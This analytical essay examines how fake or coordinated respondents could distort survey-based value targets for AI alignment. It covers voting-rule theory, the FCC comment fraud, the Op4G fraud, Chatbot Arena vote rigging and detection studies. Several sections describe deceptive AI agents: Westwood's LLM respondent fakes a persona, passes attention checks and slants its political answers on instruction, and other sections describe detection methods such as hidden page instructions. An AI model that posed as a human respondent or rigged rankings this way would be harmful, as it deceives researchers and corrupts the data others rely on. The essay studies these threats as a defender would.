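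A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest. It works well when the genuine answers are close together. If they were spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5, the trimmed mean in the table would rise by only 0.06. In the table's example, it rises by 0.33, slightly more than the ordinary mean does, because many real people answered 8, 9 or 10. Trimming removes as many answers from the top as before, but some of those are now false tens, so high genuine answers that would have been dropped stay in.

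In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, for example, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) used a target that ignores the strength of opinions. For each topic, they calculated a *value polarity score*, the weighted share of respondents on the "for" side of the scale's midpoint, from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study data. They then asked models to imagine surveying a few random people about the topic, and had another model label each imagined reply as for or against. They measured a model's alignment as the correlation between its scores and a population's across all the topics.

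If higher answers count as being in favour, a false 10 affects this score no more than a false 6, and real supporters gain nothing by exaggerating. Extra respondents can still change the score. The 60 false tens in the table raise the share in favour by 3.4 percentage points, or about 2.6 standard errors. One distorted topic would have little effect on Rystrøm and colleagues' comparison, because they correlate the rank order of many topics. A developer who used each topic's score as a separate training target would not have that protection.

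The full distribution of answers is a more demanding target than the average, but it has no more protection against false answers. If an option has a share *p* of the genuine answers and *q* of the false ones, the false answers change its overall share by *e*(*q* − *p*), so no option can gain or lose more than *e*, or 4.8 percentage points in this case. Czolgowski and Iyasele measure the difference between distributions as a distance along the scale, as Wedgwood and colleagues do. When all the false answers are tens, this distance equals the shift in the mean, 0.29 points.

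It is also vulnerable to manipulation that barely changes the average. If 30 of the false answers were ones and 30 were tens, the mean would rise by only 0.07, but the country would look more divided than it is. A median is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to reflect how many people hold each view, because it contains no information about minority views.

### Why averages reward exaggeration

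Real respondents can distort an average too. If the average is 4 and someone's honest answer is 7, they can bring the result closer to 7 by answering 10. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, part of a biography of him). He preferred the median because a majority would consider any other figure too high or too low.

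Suppose everyone in the invented survey of 1,200 wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest answer. The 470 people whose honest answer is 5 or more want a higher result, so they say 10. The other 730 want a lower one, so they say 1. The average settles at 4.53, and nobody can improve the result for themselves by changing their answer. The mean has risen by only about half a point because the two sides partly cancel out, but every answer from 2 to 9 has disappeared. *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation* analyses this kind of vote in large populations and finds that the two sides cancel out completely when average opinion is at the midpoint of the scale.

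In other models, only some people lie. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, consider a policymaker who sets policy after polling people with different information and ideologies. In a small poll, everyone may find it best to be honest, likely in part because a single lie could push the policy further than the liar wants. In a large poll, centrists may answer truthfully while extremists do not. An analyst who ignores this gets a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error.

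There is some experimental evidence that people exaggerate when their answers are averaged. In Puppe and Rollmann (2021), *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, participants divided a fixed budget among several projects. When the result was the average of their proposals and the best strategy was easy to work out, participants made extreme proposals, as the theory predicted. The results for a version of the median rule were more mixed.

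These participants voted on a decision under a known rule, unlike most people who answer a values survey today. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators, whose judgements developers use to train models, answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines those judgements. If so, a developer who publishes the rule for turning survey answers into a target would put respondents in a situation more like the laboratory one, although each would still have very little influence.

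### What a median can guarantee

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by lying. The median is strategy-proof when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a line and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the median is 4 and your honest answer is 7. Answering 10 instead leaves the median at 4, because your answer was already above it. Answering 2 either leaves the median at 4 or moves it further from 7.

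Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a broader result for rules that use only each person's favourite point. If such a rule is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike, and never chooses a result when another would suit everyone better, it must take the median of people's answers and some fixed ballots added by the designer. There are always fewer fixed ballots than people. If three people answer 2, 4 and 9 and the designer adds two ballots at 5, the result is 5. The fixed ballots pull the outcome towards a default without giving anyone a reason to lie. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that the theorem also holds when only certain points on the line are available, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

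The assumption that preferences have a single peak may fail for an AI's values. Someone might prefer either a firmly religious or a firmly secular chatbot to a vague compromise. Such preferences have two peaks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Moulin also noted that single-peakedness does not extend directly to two dimensions, and a survey target may involve dozens of questions. A person who cares about the combination of answers could have a reason to lie about one of them.

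The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that turn people's rankings of the options into a single choice. If people may rank the options in any order, no satisfactory rule of this kind is strategy-proof. Every rule gives someone a reason to lie in at least some situations, though not necessarily in every survey, unless it always follows one predetermined person or never chooses anything outside a fixed pair of options.

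*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to training on preference data. It shows that one strategic person can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In the paper's example, that person disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates their preference about a reply feature that nobody cares about.

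Kleine Buening and colleagues treat training as an election and show that with *k* people, any strategy-proof method can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. For example, a method that always follows one person may do the opposite of what everyone else wants, and a method that chooses between two fixed options may have to pick one that everyone dislikes. This limit does not predict how a typical system would perform.

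Their remedy estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate. This leaves only a small incentive to lie, and the results approach the best possible ones as the number of people and comparisons grows, provided the developer can adjust each feature independently. The results also depend on the people giving feedback being representative of the population, which they would not be if some respondents were fake.

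*Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2018) points out that a median resists lies by individuals and even by coalitions, but that a person can gain by submitting several identical ballots. The paper describes rules that remove this advantage. On a scale from 1 to 10, one such rule sets a default, say 5, and keeps it unless everyone's answer is on the same side of it, in which case it chooses the answer closest to 5. Extra copies of an answer have no effect because the rule ignores how many people gave each answer. But in a survey of 1,200 people, some answers will almost always fall on each side of 5, so the result would be 5 whatever the other respondents thought.

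### What happens when the target keeps updating?

With a time-indexed target, a developer might try to limit the damage by moving only part of the way towards each new survey wave:

*T*ₙ = *T*ₙ₋₁ + *λ*(*S*ₙ − *T*ₙ₋₁).

Here *T*ₙ is the target after wave *n*, *S*ₙ is the survey's result, and *λ* is the fraction of the gap that the developer closes. If the target starts out correct, real opinion stays the same and every wave overstates it by *b*, the target's error after *n* waves is

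*b*(1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ).

Suppose the target moves 30% of the way toward each new survey result, and every wave is half a point too high. The target is off by 0.15 after one wave and by 0.33 after three, and the error approaches 0.5 as the waves continue. In a survey like the first example, a manipulator would need about 110 false answers of ten per wave to do this. Slow updating delays the manipulation but does not prevent it. With waves five years apart, someone might have time to discover the problem, but a target that updated monthly would be off by 0.33 in three months.

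Slow updating does reduce chance errors, which fall in both directions and partly cancel out. With *λ* at 0.3, the target's typical chance error eventually falls to about 42% of a single wave's. A bias in one direction remains, so a contaminated target may look reassuringly stable. The target also lags behind real changes in opinion. If opinion rose by one point and stayed there, the target would rise by only 0.66 points after three waves with no false answers.

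A single manipulated wave has a smaller initial effect than it would if the developer copied each wave's result directly, but the effect lasts longer. An error of 0.5 in one wave puts the target off by 0.15, then by 0.11 and 0.07 after the next two honest waves. If all later waves are honest, these errors add up to 0.5, the same total as if the developer had copied the false result and replaced it with an honest one in the next wave.

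Developers could also make each update easier to inspect. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to keep AI systems in line with changing values without repeating expensive training. A jury of models ranks possible decisions, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Auditors can check each model's ranking and how the rule reached its result. They could find that the results matched a few models' rankings much more often than the others', but they would still have to find out whether the people whose views shaped the jury were real.

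Moulin's fixed ballots are another way to slow a target's movement. Suppose a developer adds 399 ballots at the previous target of 3 to the 1,200 answers in the table, then takes the median. A manipulator now needs 480 false answers of 10 to move the target to 4, instead of 81. A smaller campaign doesn't move the target at all, even if it is repeated in later waves. But if a campaign succeeds once, the developer will place the next 399 ballots at 4, and the target will stay there even if the next wave contains only the same genuine answers as before.

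## Can organised groups of real people tilt a survey?

A movement that wants to tilt a survey can have its own members take part instead of inventing respondents. Because the people in such a *coordinated response campaign* are real, and often give their honest opinions, a check for fake respondents would not detect it. An invented example shows how much a campaign could change the results of three kinds of survey.

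### One campaign, three designs

Suppose a country has 40 million adults, two million of whom belong to a religious movement. If 90% of members and 30% of everyone else agree with some statement, the true national figure is 33%.

In an open online consultation, anyone with the link can answer. If one member in 100 responds to the movement's appeal, and one other adult in 1,000 finds the consultation and answers it, members supply 20,000 of the 58,000 answers and the result is 51%. The organisers can recruit as many people as they can persuade and give them a text to copy, but they can't stop their opponents from doing the same or control how officials interpret the count.

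People must join an opt-in panel before the company offers them surveys. Suppose the panel has 50,000 people, of whom 5% are members of the movement, as in the country as a whole. If 10,000 more members sign up, they make up 21% of the panel, and a typical survey of it would show 42.5% agreeing. The organisers control who joins but not which surveys the company offers them. Researchers may also set quotas for age and sex, although a large movement can recruit people who fit them.

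With a probability sample, the organisers lose control over who enters. Suppose researchers invite 2,400 people at random and half of them answer. About 120 of those invited are members of the movement, and 60 of them would normally respond. The organisers don't know which members were invited, so they would have to urge all two million to answer if asked. Even if every invited member answered, the result would rise only to about 36%. Coaching would add only half a percentage point, even if it got all 60 of the usual respondents to agree instead of 54.

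This protection weakens when few people respond. If only 5% normally respond, researchers have to invite 24,000 people to get 1,200 answers, and about 1,200 of the people invited are members. A campaign that raised the members' response rate to 20% would push the result to 40%, nearly as far as in the opt-in panel.

### The TikTok surge on Prolific

In late July 2021 Sarah Frank, who had recently finished high school, posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people small sums to take part in studies. The video had more than four million views within a month. In Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Charalambides (2021) reports around 30,000 new sign-ups, heavily skewed towards women in their 20s.

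Women had given about half of the responses on the platform. According to Futurism, Prolific's co-founder Phelim Bradley said their share rose as high as 75% for a few days before falling back to about 60%. Some studies were even more skewed, including one in which 91% of the 300 respondents were women and 7% were men. Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021) reports Bradley's estimate that the surge had disrupted about 4,600 studies, around a third of those active at the time. He thought most could be salvaged.

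Weighting can repair some of this damage, but it makes the results less precise. To balance the sexes in the study of 300, an analyst would have to give each man the weight of 13 women, and the result would be about as precise as one from a balanced sample of 78 people. Weighting by sex also wouldn't help if young women who follow TikTok creators differ from other women on the question being studied. Prolific credited its fees to researchers whose samples were less than 25% male, and let them exclude people who had joined after the video. Charalambides warned that excluding these people could leave researchers with less naive participants, who had already taken part in many studies.

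Frank was recommending a way to earn money, and nobody told her viewers what to answer. The episode is good evidence that one popular appeal can change the make-up of an opt-in panel within days, but not that a campaign could steer a particular question, because the newcomers had no common aim and spread across thousands of studies. The change was also unusually easy to detect because most studies record sex, and researchers were asking about the imbalance within two weeks. A movement that recruited men and women of all ages would leave no such sign unless the survey asked about membership.

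### Fabricated supporters at the FCC

In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), took public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

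An industry group called Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. According to internal documents, the aim was to make support for repeal look widespread and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six companies to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but the contractors made up comments and signed them with real consumers' names without their consent. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

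There were also fake comments in favour of the rules. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million under false names, and investigators couldn't trace the source of another 1.6 million. If officials had treated the comments as a vote, support for the rules would have come out somewhere between 42% and 61%, however the four million or so genuine comments were split. When two campaigns oppose each other, the result mostly reflects their relative size rather than the public's view.

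The FCC case is little help in estimating how many real people a campaign can mobilise, since most of the supposed commenters either didn't exist or didn't know about the comments filed under their names. It does show that a movement that hires a contractor to bring its supporters to a survey might get invented supporters instead, without having asked for them. The case also doesn't show that the fake comments changed anything. The FCC repealed the rules, but it was not bound by the number of comments on either side.

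### Votes that rank AI models

Neither of these cases involved an AI system. The leaderboard on Chatbot Arena does, because the public's votes there decide how models rank. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a score *θ*, chosen so that the formula

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)))

fits all the votes as closely as possible. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.1 raises this to 52.5%. Leading developers use such platforms to evaluate and design new models, so these votes already have some influence on AI development. They measure which replies people like, however, and not what people value.

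Hiding the models' names makes it harder for a supporter to vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how well this works. For most models, a simple program trained on the words in the replies could recognise the model more than 95% of the time. In simulations based on past votes, moving one of the top five models up or down by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. But Chatbot Arena chooses models at random, so the attacker would also have to request many comparisons in which the target didn't appear. Lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 votes and about 45,000 requests. Logins and limits on each account make this more expensive, but a rich attacker could hire many real people whose votes would look legitimate. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard.

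Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use comparisons that don't include the target model. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can help the target. In their simulations, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker used only comparisons that included it. The 20,000 figure counts every comparison, so it corresponds to the number of requests in the other study, not the number of votes.

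The smallest number here comes from *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The researchers searched the finished data for the most influential votes, so this doesn't mean that any two voters could have changed the result. The top models were almost tied, so a tiny difference was enough to change their order, much as it can change a majority label when votes are almost evenly split.

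Members of a movement trying to influence a values survey can tell from the question which answer helps their side. On Chatbot Arena, working that out is the main obstacle to manipulation.

### Participation or capture?

Rigged votes and invented comments are plainly dishonest, but it is harder to say what is wrong when a movement asks people to take part and they answer truthfully.

In 2011 the Scottish Government asked the public whether the law should allow same-sex marriage. Churches and equality groups both urged their supporters to respond, and the government received 77,508 responses. Only 13% came on the standard form. Most of the others used amended forms, postcards, petitions or prepared letters. The Scottish Government's *Registration of Civil Partnerships, Same Sex Marriage* (2012) breaks down the answers by how they were submitted.

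| Route | Answers | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 43,434 | 47% | 52% |
| Prepared letters | 1,593 | 100% | 0% |
| Postcards | 26,383 | 10% | 90% |
| Petitions | 5,457 | 1% | 99% |
| All | 76,867 | 32% | 67% |

Some of the opposition came from outside Scotland. Among respondents living elsewhere in the UK, 86% were opposed, compared with 64% of those living in Scotland. In June 2012 the polling company Ipsos telephoned 1,003 Scottish adults for a poll, so the campaigns couldn't send people to take part. Its *Majority of Scots support gay marriage* reported a clear majority in favour.

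There is a good case for treating the postcards as participation. The government had invited everyone to respond, and there is no reason to think the signers didn't mean what the cards said. Someone who signs a prepared text may have less time, or less confidence in their writing, than someone who writes their own letter, but their opinion is worth as much. Opponents were also free to organise, and did. In November 2011, Dunn reported in *New appeal in marriage campaign* that the government's guidelines would treat more than 14,000 Catholic postcards as a single submission. The senders might understandably have felt cheated, though the published analysis did eventually count the postcards' answers to the main question.

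The argument for calling it capture rests on the people who didn't respond. A church can appeal to its members every week, while people who are mildly in favour of a change have no comparable organisation. The count then reflects how well each side mobilises, so presenting it as public opinion is misleading. The campaign group CARE did this in 2012 when it reported the views of 67% of respondents, some of whom lived in England, under the headline *Two-thirds of Scots not in favour of Government decision on same-sex marriage*.

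The case for calling mobilisation capture is stronger for a values survey than for an election, where few people call it that. Voters know that an election is taking place, each has one vote, and the rules say that the votes cast will decide it. Most people whose chatbot followed a values survey would never have heard of the survey. A value target is also supposed to describe the whole population, including people who didn't answer, and the figure is no more accurate because those who did answer were sincere. This criticism applies to the developer who uses the count, and not necessarily to the church, which may only want its members to be heard.

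The Scottish Government avoided this mistake. Its analysis warned that a consultation people opt into "cannot be seen to be representative" and focused on the reasons respondents gave. The Independent reported that ministers treated the result as one factor among several, and they went ahead with the legislation.

The dispute largely disappears when researchers choose the respondents at random and most of them answer. A church can then tell its members to take part without crowding out others, because its members were no more likely than anyone else to be invited. A developer who wants to hear from organised groups can still hold an open consultation to collect arguments and proposals, then put the proposals to a random sample. Collective Constitutional AI also let participants propose rules, but it limited who could take part and so avoided the problem that an open link would have caused.

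Weighting by membership is a weaker solution. In the invented opt-in panel, counting members as 5% would restore the correct figure of 33%, provided that people who joined the panel think like those who didn't. Weighting also requires a reliable figure for the movement's size, which a census may supply for a religion but seldom for a political cause. Members would also have a reason to hide their membership, because those who hid it would count for more.

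## Can bots and paid impostors pass as respondents in online panels?

A group with too few supporters to fill a survey could pay strangers or use bots to pose as respondents. Most of the evidence comes from people who faked responses for money.

### The "ants" of Op4G

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New Hampshire announced charges against eight people over data sold by two American market research companies, Op4G and Slice. Both kept panels of people to take surveys for paying clients. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million for Fraudulent Market Survey Data*, senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating answers. They and others recruited people they called "ants" to pose as legitimate survey takers and complete surveys for a small fee. Around 2018 they moved the operation to Slice,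 a new company.

Three of the eight pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in February and March 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*, the companies billed more than $10 million for tainted work, and about 90% of their revenue in later years came from false data.

The organisers told the ants how to answer the questions that decide who qualifies for a survey, and how long to spend on it. They often mixed the ants' answers with genuine ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs", according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*. The scheme was exposed by a whistleblower, Kristen Tripphahn, who had joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022.

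Most of the clients were businesses, but the victims also include universities and hospitals. In June 2026 a medical journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not establish that Op4G had sent them false data, but they no longer trusted their conclusions. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired the company in 2020 for a government-funded project on measuring mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the data were real, but that nobody could tell how badly his own were tainted. His team discarded his data and collected it all again. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held.

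That should only partly reassure an AI developer. The ants wanted their fee and had no reason to push the answers in any direction. If someone had paid them to agree with one statement about religion, the same secrecy would have hidden the bias. The panel company's quality checks would not have helped, because its leaders were running the fraud.

Fabrication by the survey company is the version of this problem that could also affect a survey with a sound random sample. National teams in the World Values Survey can hire outside firms for fieldwork, and a firm that invents interviews makes the sampling plan irrelevant. The Op4G case shows that a research company can sell made-up answers for a decade, but it is not evidence that this has happened in the World Values Survey.

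### People who look like bots

Some bogus respondents reveal themselves through implausible answers. Pew found that 12% of young adults in an opt-in sample claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost nobody holds such a licence, so nearly all of those answers must have been false. People paid per survey have a reason to say yes to such questions, because a yes may qualify them for another survey.

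Respondents who say yes to everything distort a survey result most when the true figure is small. If 1% of the public holds some view and 5% of the sample says yes to everything, the result will be about 6%. A 2020 online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that Americans were drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts that researchers who tried to replicate the study found serious problems with the data.

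Researchers have often blamed bots for bad survey answers. In 2022 Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in a sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, came from real people. Justin Sulik of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich objected that they had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated anyone who failed an attention test as a bot, although people often fail such tests. He estimates that 5% to 10% of online data are junk, depending on the platform.

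Leib Litman and his colleagues investigated who was producing bad data on MTurk. They showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English to respondents with a record of poor answers, and 96% used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, and people turned up. It also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, a company that recruits online participants and screens out bad ones, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the interviews are direct evidence that many supposed bots were people abroad looking for income.

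This kind of fraud could bias a value target as well as add noise to it. Someone in India who poses as an American may give honest opinions about God or marriage, and the dataset would record them as American opinions. If many people did this, the two countries would look more alike in the data than they are.

### What Westwood's agent could do

A *synthetic respondent* is an AI agent that poses as a person and uses a language model to complete a survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested one based on OpenAI's o4-mini. He gave it an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. It kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. Each main experiment used 300 invented people.

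The agent took 20 attention checks from published research, questions that anyone who reads carefully should get right. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to have been elected president, so a question about submarine licences would probably not have caught it either. When Westwood set it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting part of the US Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of them.

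Its answers were also consistent with each other. The average rent it reported rose from $591 a month for the poorest invented people to $2,154 for the richest. Invented people over 65 had about three children on average but spent no time at children's sports events, since their children would have grown up.

The agent named 75% of American state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. He didn't compare its answers with those of a large human sample, so the study doesn't show that a thousand synthetic respondents would collectively resemble a thousand Americans. But they would only have to resemble individual Americans to enter a sample of mostly real people undetected.

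In the experiments most relevant to manipulation, Westwood added a single instruction. When he told the agent to favour one party but report its own partisanship accurately, its answers changed as follows.

| Answer | No instruction | Favour Democrats | Favour Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself a Democrat | 30.3% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Calls itself a Republican | 27.0% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Approves of President Trump | 34% | 0% | 98% |
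| Would vote Republican in 2028 | 38.3% | 1.0% | 97.3% |

Pollsters often use weighting to correct a sample with too many members of one party, but that would not work here because the fake Democrats still count as Democrats, whatever they say about the president. In a values survey, an agent could likewise claim the religion, age and region the researchers expect and slant only its answer to the question that matters to its owner. In another experiment, an instruction never to answer negatively about China cut the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival from 86% to 12%.

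Westwood then calculated how many fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had an average sample of 1,599, and changing the leader would have taken between 10 and 52 fake answers. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of average size, 10 extra answers overturn a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and 52 overturn a lead of about 3.2. Moving the result beyond the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. The calculation assumes that the fakes have already got into the sample, and Westwood notes that polls that recruit by random phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

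He estimates that completing a typical survey costs about five cents. Since a standard survey might pay $1.50, a fraudster would keep nearly all the fee. In the earlier condition *p* × *B* > *C*, the cost *C* of each false answer could therefore be negative for a manipulator, as long as obtaining and keeping the accounts cost little.

### Getting into the panel

The main dispute is whether accounts are that easy to obtain. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that research on this threat, including Westwood's, fails to distinguish three cases. In the first, a person asks a chatbot for help with an answer, usually to an open-ended question. In the second, a person gives an agent the link to a survey and lets it fill in the answers. In the third, an agent operates inside a managed panel with no human involvement and maintains an identity from one survey to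 the next. Each case calls for different evidence and defences, and in their view Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given.

They point out that panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each member over time, checking devices, keeping records of past behaviour and looking for unusual patterns across many surveys at once. An agent that passes every attention check would still need an account with a credible history, and agents working together would have to avoid looking coordinated. Litman makes the same objection, comparing Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault. Rothschild and colleagues worry that exaggerated claims will draw money away from more pressing problems and damage the reputation of survey methods that face little risk.

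One of the five, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it. They disclose both ties. In February 2026 they submitted their letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's study, and the journal rejected it on 22 May. Between those dates, the journal gave Westwood its Cozzarelli Prize for scientific excellence and originality. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that he tested every AI detection method then in use and that all failed. His study tested 20 attention checks and a few other kinds of question, which can't support so broad a claim. Neither the prize nor the rejection shows whether the critics are right about panels.

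They are right on that point. Westwood never tried to enter a commercial panel, and he acknowledges that an attacker would have to create or buy accounts and be selected for the survey. To save time, he had the model produce most of its answers without entering them on a survey website. The 99.8% therefore reflects the content of the answers, and provides little evidence about whether a system that monitors how respondents type would have detected anything.

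The objection about code is weaker. Rothschild and colleagues write that Westwood withholds his code, so no one can validate his main claims. Westwood says the code for generating answers and the analysis code are public, and that he withheld only the scripts that submit answers to a survey site. Others can therefore check how the agent responds to questions, but not how it behaves on the page.

Their distinction between an agent that a person helps and one that works alone may also matter less to a manipulator than to a researcher, because a manipulator doesn't need the agent to work alone. Litman found a trade in accounts, and Op4G found people willing to pose as others for a small fee. Such a person could hold the account, pass the identity checks and let an agent answer the questions. No study described here has tested this combination in a working panel.

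Surveys that don't use a panel may have no barrier to fake respondents at all. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that podiatry researchers opened in September 2025 and advertised through clinical and social media networks. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the new ones. The surge was easy to notice because it was so large, but fifty fake responses spread over a month might have gone undetected.

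Random selection protects against synthetic respondents much as it does against organised volunteers. Face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the problem, as *Public opinion trends in American society* points out about two American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. The same should hold for most of the World Values Survey. AI companies' consultations are more vulnerable. Anthropic, for example, gathered its votes online, so its protection depended on how well someone had checked its recruits.

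### How common are AI respondents?

Several widely quoted figures measure how many real people seek help with their answers. Zulkey (2024) reported that about a third of online survey takers told researchers they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. Westwood cites what appears to be the same finding, 34.3% of a sample from Prolific, as a sign that AI fraud is occurring. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a later pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Such people have little reason to consult a chatbot in a values survey, where most questions only require choosing an option.

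In April 2026 Gordon and colleagues released a preprint that looked for AI agents directly. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human had probably not written. They flagged about 16% of another 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots the team ran for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

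Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. Two authors work for the company and a third used to advise it; the others are academics who said it had not paid them. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part, and objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey fraud at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved, called the study "rigorous".

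In validation, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The true miss rate for those systems is therefore unlikely to exceed about 2.4%, which is low enough for this purpose. The result is much weaker evidence about agents the company has never seen. The sample was also favourable, because Gordon's team recruited participants with high approval ratings from earlier studies.

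An independent team of university researchers reached higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). They tried 12 tests on 211 people they recruited in person and on a range of AI agents. Five tests flagged many of the agents and almost none of the people. These included an analysis of typing, tasks that few humans can do, and instructions hidden in the page where only software would read them. The team then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five tests as a possible AI.

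Some people fail by accident. If *π* is the share of AI agents, *f* the failure rate among people and *r* the failure rate on a platform, and if every agent fails, then *r* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*f*, so

*π* = (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

Setting *f* to 2.4%, the rate among the people tested in person, gives the estimates in the last column. These estimates are not in the paper.

| Source | Responses | Failed at least one test | Implied share of AI agents |
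|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 40% |

These numbers are rough. Twelve of the 200 Prolific respondents failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10% and may be no higher than among the people tested in person. More importantly, people at home can look up answers or paste text, which people supervised by a research assistant are less likely to do. If that raised the failure rate among real people online to 6%, the estimate for Prolific would be zero.

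The team tested whether better agents could have escaped notice, which would make the estimates too low. Independent experts who had not seen the survey built six agents to take it, and the tests detected all six. The tests also detected every commercial agent that ran without human help on a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt, though the team did not have Westwood's own submission software. When a person assisted the agents, one, ChatGPT Atlas, escaped detection in a third of its runs, possibly in part because of a flaw in the survey's design.

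Both studies found the most problems on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Their results for other platforms differ, partly because one study counted anyone who failed any of five tests, while the other used a single test. On Prolific, the typing analysis alone flagged 1.5%, close to Gordon's figure. But on Qualtrics' panel it flagged 11.8%, which is hard to reconcile with a general rate below 1%. The good records of Gordon's participants may explain some of the gap.

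Earlier in 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI. They reported the audit in a reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, who had asked whether online behavioural research would meet the same fate as online surveys. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. They also object that the audit did not first apply the usual measures against people getting help from chatbots, which probably inflated the result. Zhang and colleagues' audit is the better guide because it covers more platforms, has a human baseline and comes with public data. It suggests that AI agents are uncommon on the best-screened platforms and a serious problem on the worst.

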